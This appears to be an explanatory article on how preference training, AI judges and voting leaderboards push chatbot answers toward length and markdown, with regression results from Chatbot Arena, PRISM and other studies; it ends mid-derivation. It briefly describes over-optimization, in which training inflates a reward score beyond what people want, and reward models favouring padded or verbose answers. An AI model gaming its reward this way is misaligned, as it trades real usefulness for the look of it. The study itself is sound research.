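# How chatbot formatting and length became what raters expect of a good answer

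## What are the conventions, and how do raters' choices reach the model?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer written messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their answers look much alike, although rival companies build them. The answers are long and cautiously worded, with headers, bold phrases and lists in place of paragraphs, and they often end with a summary. These features are the conventions of chatbot answers. Developers train their models partly on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare answers for pay or as volunteers on public sites such as Chatbot Arena. Raters often choose answers that follow the conventions, but how far their choices explain the conventions is an open question.

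Chatbots produce headers, lists and bold type by writing markdown, plain-text marks (such as a hash sign before a header or asterisks around a bold phrase) that a chat window displays as formatting. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or avoids committing to one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. A closing summary ends an answer by repeating points it has already made.

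A rater or scoring program has a length bias if it tends to score longer answers higher when their content is no better. Format bias is the same tendency for lists, headers, bold text or emojis. Length bias is harder to identify because a longer answer may simply contain more. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting programs that score answers, therefore lists a preference for length separately from a preference for verbosity, meaning needless detail or repetition.

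The researcher Nathan Lambert illustrates the change in his RLHF Book with a question about how to sleep better. His example of an early model's answer is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. His example of a modern answer has a title, a goal under a bold label, a numbered list for tonight, bulleted daily habits, a rule of thumb in monospaced type and a final suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists.

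### One question, answered before and after preference training

A cleaner comparison comes from Tülu 3, a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert helped build. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the book, Lambert prints two answers to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. One is from a model that had learned only from example answers, and the other is from the same model after preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that raters, or a program standing in for them, prefer.

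The earlier model answered in four plain paragraphs totaling a little under 300 words. The later one wrote about 500 words, opening with two paragraphs of prose, followed by five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted section on applications, a numbered section on challenges and a closing paragraph on current research. The earlier answer already contained much of the substance. It named robotics, video games, prosthetics and language processing in one sentence, while the later answer gave a similar set its own section. It also covered in one sentence the difficulties that the later answer split into four labeled points. Lambert considers the information similar and attributes the added structure, formatting and length to preference training.

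One pair of answers cannot show how often this happens, and this pair contains little hedging and no real closing summary. But because both models were built from the same version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the pair does show that the form changed in a later stage of training, after the model had already learned to answer questions.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's book, an untuned Llama model was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the name and then continued with stray fragments of web pages. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. The method Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, which became standard, begins with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote example answers,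 and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them token by token on roughly 13,000 prompts.

These demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Some tasks, such as sorting a tweet by sentiment, needed only a word or two, so these lengths are weak evidence of how the contractors would have answered an open question. Still, InstructGPT is unlikely to have picked up any long-windedness by copying such short demonstrations.

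Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers written by the model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a collection of such pairs is called preference data. Some rating screens ask how strongly a person prefers one answer, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce the reply to a simple choice before training on it. He adds that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Developers also can't tell from a pair whether the winner was chosen for its accuracy or for its bullet points.

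OpenAI then trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater passed over. The reward model treats the chance of that choice as

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

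Equal scores mean each answer has an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. OpenAI tested its reward models by holding back one group of contractors at a time. The models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 70% of those made by the held-out group. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, so the models had little room to improve.

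In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score, unlike a demonstration, applies to the whole answer. If answers with lists won more often in the preference data, for whatever reason, a list can raise the score, and training will then favor lists even on prompts where no rater saw one. Training can considerably amplify a slight preference in the data.

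Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It rests on a piece of algebra. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty for drifting. For any reward $r$, the best possible model $\pi^*$ under that penalty has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out and which one can solve for the reward:

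$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The formula for a rater's choice uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a quantity that the developer can maximize directly, with $\pi_\theta$ as the model in training:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

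Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Any differences between chosen and rejected answers, including their layout, affect the language model directly.

The Tülu 3 team used a variant of DPO that divides each logarithm by the answer's length in tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that this helps counter the length bias common in both human and model preferences. Lambert's second, longer answer came from a model trained this way.

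### Judges that are not people

OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a person, judged the answers that shaped Tülu 3's general style. For each prompt, the team collected answers from four models, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. None of these four headings mentions length or layout. The answer with the highest average rating became the winner, and a lower-rated answer drawn at random became the loser. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 334,000 pairs.

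GPT-4o served here as an AI judge, a language model that replaces a person in choosing the better of two answers or scoring a single one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. AI judges are also cheaper. In *Lecture 7*, a set of slides from 2026, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He describes AI feedback as the eventual default, though leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

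An AI judge's choices often depend on human ones, because many such models have themselves gone through preference training. These judges can also distort the preferences they learned. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and put the rephrased copies before the originals, which doubled the list's length without adding information. Two judges of that period, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

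### Three explanations

In a May 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chatbots' bullet points and formal, dull manner came from the raters or from the mathematics of training. Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who then led its post-training team, thought some of it was "just what people like", including bullet points, structured responses and often the "big info dumps". He also suspected that accidental copying between companies helped make chatbots sound alike. A worker hired to write or label answers might paste the task into a favorite chatbot and hand in the result, which would carry one model's habits into another's training data.

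Schulman suggested that chatbot answers are long partly because the raters who compare them for developers tend to judge one message at a time. A clarifying question or a brief reply that invites a follow-up then looks less complete than an answer that covers every possibility, even if it would have served the conversation better. He also wondered whether speed plays a part, since readers want text to get to the point when it arrives slowly but can skim it when it arrives all at once. Schulman knew the process well, but he offered these explanations as conjectures and cited no measurements. He said it was unclear how much of the length was a quirk of post-training and how much was what people actually want.

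That uncertainty leaves three possible explanations, which can all be partly true. OpenAI (2022) had already combined two of them in the post that launched ChatGPT, attributing the model's verbosity to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a reward score after it has stopped matching what people want.

One explanation is that raters prefer answers that follow the conventions, and training teaches models to produce them. Lambert leans toward this explanation for length, arguing that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, so a model trained to match the average rater will write longer answers. If so, people with no experience of chatbots should share the preference. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT, before ChatGPT existed, were closer to having no such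 experience than today's raters are, but they weren't judging only by their own preferences either. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations told them that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling.

The conventions may instead be training artifacts, habits that came from the data or the algorithm without any rater asking for them. Chatbot text pasted in by a hurried worker would be one source. If so, the conventions should appear even where raters do not favor them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small test of 30 pairs in which one answer used markdown and the other was prose. Two human annotators picked the markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, too close to half to establish a preference. Four of five AI judges picked it more often than the humans did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-4o, stayed near the human rate, so the test does not show that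 the model that labeled Tülu 3's data favors markdown more than people do.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. Such figures are hard to interpret without a human baseline. The paper traces biases of this kind to the training data of widely used reward models. Since that data records choices made by people or AI judges, an imbalance in it may reflect what they really liked, or it may be an accident of how someone assembled the data.

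The remaining possibility is a loop in which chatbots produce answers in a certain form, users come to regard that form as the mark of a good answer, and their later choices train the next models to produce more of it. Schulman touched on the idea in passing when he said he had caught himself using "delve", a word chatbots were known for, and did not know whether he had picked it up from the model. If there is a loop, a rater should like headers and bullets more after months of chatbot use than before, and newcomers should like them less than regular users do. A poll of experienced raters cannot detect this, because they would make the same choices whether they had always liked that form or had learned to like it from chatbots.

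## How much do length and formatting count in Chatbot Arena votes?

Chatbot Arena's operators have used volunteers' votes to estimate how much an answer's chance of winning rises with its length, headers, lists and bold text. Length has by far the largest effect, and the other three matter little between answers of equal length.

### A blind vote by volunteers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 as part of a research group called LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can choose either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking.

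Hiding the models' names keeps a company's reputation out of the vote, but voters still see an answer's length and formatting. They get no instructions like those OpenAI gave its contractors, so nobody tells them to mark down a rambling answer. They are unpaid and judge replies to their own prompts, which LMArena considers a reason to trust their votes. Many of the prompts are technical. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, about a quarter of the newer prompts involved coding, and slightly more than half were in English.

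### How style control works

The Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model gives each answer its own score, whereas the Arena gives each chatbot a single strength, $\beta$, that applies to all its answers. When chatbot A appears on the left and chatbot B on the right, A's chance of winning is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 in A's column, −1 in B's and 0 in every other chatbot's. The outcome is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did. The site then converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

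This formula has no term for style, so a chatbot that wins by writing longer answers gains as much strength as one that wins by being right. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds columns describing the two answers. They cover the number of tokens, headers, list elements and bold elements. For each feature, let $a$ be the amount in the left answer and $b$ the amount in the right one. The regression starts from the relative difference

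$$d = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by the total makes the gap proportional to the size of the answers. An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, and $d$ is about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and $d$ is 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. For markdown the measure is cruder. Taken as written, the formula gives 1 when one answer has a single header and the other has none, and it also gives 1 when the count is ten to none.

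LMSYS then normalizes each difference so that the coefficients are comparable across features. With $z_k$ for the normalized difference in feature $k$ and $\gamma_k$ for its coefficient, the full model is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the style coefficients together. A style coefficient is how much the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, rise when the difference in that feature grows by one unit and everything else in the formula stays the same. A chatbot's strength now describes how it would fare against a rival whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

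The regression can separate style from strength because each chatbot's style varies from answer to answer. If chatbot A usually beats chatbot B and usually writes more, those facts alone don't show whether length helped. But B writes the longer answer in some of their matches, and if A wins fewer of those, the length coefficient goes up. The coefficient therefore doesn't just reflect the tendency of strong chatbots to write long answers. It may still reflect content, because the longer answer may also be the better one, which is why LMSYS presents its analysis as observational.

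### What the coefficients mean

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with the markdown features alone and with length alone:

| Feature | Length and markdown | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Converting these into chances of winning requires knowing the size of one unit, which depends on how the differences were normalized. The LMSYS post does not define "normalize", but in regression it usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread. One unit would then be one standard deviation of the relative difference.

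On that reading, take two equally strong chatbots, so that $\beta_A - \beta_B = 0$, and let A's answer be one unit longer with the same formatting. A's chance of winning is

$$\sigma(0.249) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.249}} \approx 0.56$$

The extra length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. That is equivalent to $400 \times 0.249 / \ln 10$, or about 43, rating points. An answer two units longer would win about 62% of the time.

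Markdown adds far less than length does. At equal length, one extra unit of lists raises an answer's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 50.8%, or about 5 rating points. Headers are worth about 4 points and bold text about 3. An answer one unit ahead on all four features would win 58% of the time, and length would account for roughly three quarters of that advantage.

These odds are modest for a single vote, but their effect adds up over thousands. If a chatbot's answers were usually half a unit shorter than its opponents', the shorter length would lower its score by about 22 points in a ranking without style control.

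### Why the effect of lists shrinks

With the markdown features alone, lists have a coefficient of 0.111, worth about 19 points. Adding length to the regression cuts that coefficient by almost three quarters, probably because answers with more list items tend to be longer. Without a length variable, the regression attributes to lists wins that length would otherwise explain.

For ordinary linear regression this relation has an exact form, which logistic regression follows approximately:

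$$\gamma_{\text{list, without length}} \approx \gamma_{\text{list}} + \gamma_{\text{length}} \cdot \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is how many units longer an answer tends to be for each extra unit of lists, at equal headers and bold text. LMSYS did not publish $\delta$, but its coefficients imply a value of about 0.32, the solution to $0.111 = 0.031 + 0.249\,\delta$. Even a moderate tendency for lists to come with longer answers could therefore account for the whole drop. By contrast, leaving out markdown raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

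Which list coefficient to use depends on the question. The smaller one is for answers of equal length, so it comes closer to measuring whether voters like the look of a list. The larger one includes the effect of the extra length that usually comes with a list. A developer who wants to know whether a list-heavy chatbot would get more votes might care more about the larger one, because the lists would also make the chatbot's answers longer.

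### Which chatbots gained and lost

Style control changed the order of the leaderboard considerably, as these overall ranks from August 2024 show:

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
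| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models fell furthest in the table. Grok-2 mini, from Elon Musk's xAI, dropped from 6th to 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model from Anthropic, climbed from 16th to 10th. The top place did not change. LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and why Claude ranked below its reputation among users. Style appears to explain a good part of both.

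Style evidently influenced votes on harder prompts too, as the separate ranking for those prompts shifted in the same direction. Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th and GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for markdown than from controlling for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A control's effect on a chatbot's score depends on both the coefficient and how much the chatbot's answers usually differ from its rivals' on that feature. The pattern would make sense if Opus's answers were close to ordinary length but had unusually little markdown. Controlling only for markdown also attributes some of length's effect to formatting, which may be why Opus ranks higher with that control alone than with both.

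Ranks can also exaggerate the change. Many scores were close together, so a small change in score could move a chatbot past several others. At the time, chatbots whose scores were too close to tell apart shared a rank, which is why four of those in the table start in 6th place. Arena has since given each model its own rank, along with a range showing how high or low its true rank might be.

### Tone, emojis and a second look at the votes

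In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), the same LMArena team added tone and emojis to the regression. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to judge only the chatbot's manner, not how cheerful the subject was. The resulting coefficients are the latest full set the Arena's operators have published.

Length again had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, followed by headers at 0.029, lists at 0.020 and bold text at 0.014. These are close to the 2024 values, and the change for length amounts to only about two rating points. Emojis, at −0.004, made almost no difference. The coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. All four are much smaller than the coefficient for length, but the post does not explain how the tone categories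 were scaled, so comparing them directly with the other features is risky.

When LMArena removed length and markdown from the regression, the effects of tone grew. The penalty for a neutral tone went from −0.026 to −0.046, and the advantage of a very positive tone went from 0.029 to 0.042. Lists had shown the same pattern, and the explanation may be the same. Enthusiastic answers may also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

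The raw results suggest a much larger effect, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates don't account for length, accuracy or which chatbot wrote the answer. In LMArena's own example of a negative tone, the chatbot scolds the user for including a needless detail in a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, then answers seven when the correct number is one. A voter could reject that answer because it is wrong, whatever they thought of its tone.

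Voters generally preferred warmer answers, but very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who had asked the chatbot to insult them. When Arena adjusted its ranking to account for tone and emojis as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Style alone predicts little of a vote, according to an outside analysis. Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 usable votes from a dataset LMArena released in July 2025, using 11 features such as word count, paragraph count and several kinds of markdown, but not the content of the answers. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, the prediction ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest feature. The number of bullet points had a slightly negative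 effect, while the Arena's estimate for lists was slightly positive, but both were near zero.

Unlike style control, Liu's regression did not include the strength of each chatbot, so the coefficient for word count could partly reflect that some chatbots both write more and answer better. To check this, Liu looked separately at matches between chatbots whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In those matches, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraphs and bullet points became more important. Because paragraph count also rises with length, its coefficient may include part of length's effect.

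In those close matches, a prediction using style ranked the winner higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for one based only on which chatbots were competing. Style improves accuracy a little, but the prediction remains poor, and most of what separates the winner from the loser is still unexplained. The figures support a weaker claim than Liu's conclusion that "formatting decides the winner" when chatbots are evenly matched.

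### From an optional view to the default

LMSYS introduced style control as an alternative to the main ranking, but it has since become the standard view for text. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, lists it as the default for the ranking of October 28, 2026. Arena's own pages don't give the date of the switch. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the *Leaderboard Changelog* has recorded every change of method since July 2025, but the changelog, which begins on July 14 of that year, has no entry for the switch. The switch therefore most likely came between August 2024 and mid-July 2025, and probably late in that period, because LMArena's April 2025 post still listed the overall ranking separately from the style-controlled one.

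Arena made an exception for chatbots that search the web. On August 26, 2025, it returned their leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, saying that the effects of style "are different for search than they are for ordinary chat" and needed study. It did not say how they differed. This is a reason to treat the published coefficients as estimates for ordinary chat on one website, not as a general measure of human taste.

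The same technique can correct for things other than style. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its one-to-one chats into blind comparisons partway through. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added a column to the regression for each effect, as LMSYS had done for length.

Arena wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because good formatting and prose help people understand an answer. It was more concerned that polish might hide errors, so it built an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The checks covered more than two million claims and found only a weak link between how often people preferred a model and how accurate it was. Arena also noted that a long answer full of facts may win a vote because it seems comprehensive,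 even if it introduces errors.

### Do other voting systems show the same preference?

Visitors to the Arena come to compare chatbots, and they may judge differently from people who just want an answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a test closer to ordinary use. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs an app where people can chat with many models. The app occasionally offers them a choice between two replies, one from the model they are already using and one from a rival. They can decline before seeing either reply, and the app hides the models' names until they have chosen.

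About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons. Only 12% of prompts involved coding, around half the share in the Arena's 2025 data. The participants were still far from representative of the public. Their median age was 31, and 89% had a college education.

Scale's participants also favored longer answers. The left answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Participants could instead call both answers good or both bad, which Scale counted as ties. If position on the screen made no difference, 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

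That is a much larger effect than the Arena's 56%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, far more than separates most pairs of answers. Scale's figure is also a raw win rate, not adjusted for which chatbot wrote the longer answer. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ranking before any correction, so some of the wins for longer answers may have come from that model's other strengths.

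Scale AI used its own version of style control, which adds differences in token count, markdown elements and loading time to the Bradley-Terry formula. It measures length by the absolute difference in tokens, while the Arena uses the relative difference. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Scale reports that longer answers and richer formatting both raised an answer's chances of winning in the combined regression, but it did not publish the coefficients, so readers can't compare the size of these effects with the Arena's.

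Scale accidentally tested the effect of formatting on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. When Scale requested answers through OpenAI's programming interface, the models often returned text without consistent markdown. Scale showed participants that text unchanged, and both models tended to rank low. Correcting for markdown alone lifted o3 from 9th to 5th and raised o4-mini's score, but not its rank. With all the corrections applied together, o3 returned to 9th. These results suggest that missing formatting hurt the two models, but they also differed from their rivals in other ways, and Scale lists the inconsistent markdown as a possible source of error.

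Slower answers also tended to win. Scale suspects that people take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but says that something missing from the regression could explain the result instead. Correcting for loading time dropped the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from 2nd to 7th, and the version without it only from 2nd to 4th.

The French government has run a blind comparison site for a general, mostly French-speaking public since October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voting requires no account, and schools and universities use the site widely. Its creators warn that longer, more confident or more conversational answers, and answers with more emojis, may win even when the information is no better. They also expect faster answers to do better, the opposite of what Scale found,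 but they have not published a measured effect for any of these features. Their ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, and they have released the conversations and votes, so other researchers could add the style columns and estimate how much length and formatting count with French voters.

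## Do raters want the form itself or the better content that comes with it?

When two answers have nearly the same content, people tend to prefer the one with more structure but to reject one that is merely padded. So when longer answers win votes, much of their advantage probably comes from what the extra words add, or seem to add.

### Why votes can't settle the question

If voters cared only about how many useful points an answer makes, longer answers would still win more of their votes, because making more points takes more words. Content would then be a confounder, something that influences the vote and also tends to accompany length, the feature under study.

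When the Arena's regression did not control for length, it attributed some of length's effect to lists. A regression that does not control for content likewise attributes some of content's effect to length. The Arena's length coefficient could therefore reflect raters' preference for length alone, for content alone, or for both. LMSYS could separate the effect of lists from that of length by counting tokens, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much useful content an answer contains.

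The effects of different formatting features are also hard to separate, since an answer with headers is likely to have lists and bold text too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes from compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. Headers and lists were each associated with winning, but each association shrank by about 60% once the regression included the other kinds of formatting.

An experiment can separate form from content by changing only one feature of an answer. Ideally, raters would compare two answers to the same question, with the same facts and the same mistakes, shown in random order. A test of layout would also keep the wording the same, and a test of length would keep the layout the same. Layout tests can come close to this ideal because turning a paragraph into a list requires few new words. Length tests can't, because extra words always add something, even if it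 is only repetition, so the result depends on what the extra words are.

A study can better show whether raters want the form itself if it changes the form while keeping the content the same. Ratings of ordinary answers are therefore the weakest evidence, even after researchers adjust for other features. Having a model write a new answer of a chosen length is better, but this changes the content too. Rewriting an existing answer preserves more of the content, and displaying the same text in two ways preserves all of it.

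### What people rewarded in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations between crowd workers and chatbots, collected in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to show how much they valued qualities in an AI answer, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

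Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 of these answers, which came from 21 models and went to 1,396 people living in 35 countries. They measured 12 features of each answer by computer and fitted the formula

$$s = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_m + \pi_p + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the rating, $x_k$ is the amount of feature $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the rating the formula doesn't explain. The term $\alpha_c$ is a separate baseline for each conversation, so the analysis compares only answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. This removes differences between lenient and strict raters, and between questions that need long answers and those that don't. The terms $\mu_m$ and $\pi_p$ adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

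In PRISM, length had the largest coefficient. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more rating points, other variables being equal. The increase per standard deviation was 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. Wording typical of refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by about two points. Length also had a much larger coefficient than formatting in the Arena's regression, although PRISM and the Arena used different rating scales and participants.

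These effects are modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best- and worst-rated answers in a conversation. The model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised that to 25.6%.

Even in this comparison, the longer of two answers to a prompt may also have been more informative. The researchers did not directly measure accuracy or usefulness. They estimated factual content by counting numbers and capitalized words, and this count was barely related to how factual the participants considered an answer. Because the measure was so crude, the length coefficient probably includes some of the effect of content. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations.

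Participants also rated their favorite answer on seven qualities after each conversation. When that answer was longer than its rivals, they tended to rate it as more factual and informative and as covering more viewpoints. When it had more lists and headings, they tended to rate it as more helpful and creative. The links were weak, and could equally mean that the longer answers were more informative or that their length made them look that way.

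Later in the conversations, participants rated two replies from the same model, which allows a stricter comparison. Length was still associated with higher ratings, but its coefficient was only 1.84. Part of the 5.56 may therefore reflect differences between models that an average adjustment for each model doesn't capture, although later messages also differ from opening ones in other ways.

Length mattered more when the prompt was long, and its coefficient was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. This pattern would fit with people wanting longer answers when there was more to say. A simple liking for long text would not obviously depend on the subject.

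#### Who wanted shorter answers

Participants could also write comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used a set of coding rules to search these comments and found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. An independent coder found that the rules missed roughly four in five such requests, so the true shares were probably higher.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and the pattern held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. On the fitted line, the length coefficient is about 6 points lower for someone who made such a request in all their other conversations than for someone who made none, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. Few participants asked nearly that often.

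Their slider settings were much less informative. How people ranked the qualities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length. None of the sliders mentioned length, and someone who puts factual accuracy first might want a short answer or a long one. So a developer who asks users only about broad values would learn little about how long answers should be.

People also varied widely in how they responded to length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average length weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives longer answers lower ratings. Training on the average rater's choices would move the model away from what these people want.

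PRISM capped the length of its answers, so they were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. At that length, a few more words may make room for an explanation. The results don't show whether people would choose 800 words over 500.

### When a model writes a longer answer on purpose

In *Style over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. They rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

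Raters who mark down a short answer aren't necessarily biased, because the answer may leave out something the reader needs. Ranking it below an answer that contains false statements is harder to justify. Wu and Aji then collected separate judgments on accuracy and other qualities instead of one overall choice. This improved the AI judges' evaluations but made no significant difference for crowd workers, which suggests that the workers often missed the errors rather than forgave them.

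In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested length more directly with practicing attorneys. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 tasks, such as drafting a memo or analyzing a contract, at three quality levels labeled intermediate, good and excellent. The attorneys preferred the higher-quality version in 66.9% of comparisons. But that version was also longer 99.3% of the time, so the attorneys could have been responding to either quality or length.

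To separate the two, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write the weaker one again at greater length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new version aimed for 1,400, which reversed the gap. Twelve of the original attorneys then made 300 judgments on pairs they had seen before, with these results:

| Excellent answer compared with | Win rate when it was longer | Win rate when it was shorter |
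|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original advantage between quality and length. Let $Q$ be the part that stays the same when the lengths are reversed and $L$ the part that changes sign:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

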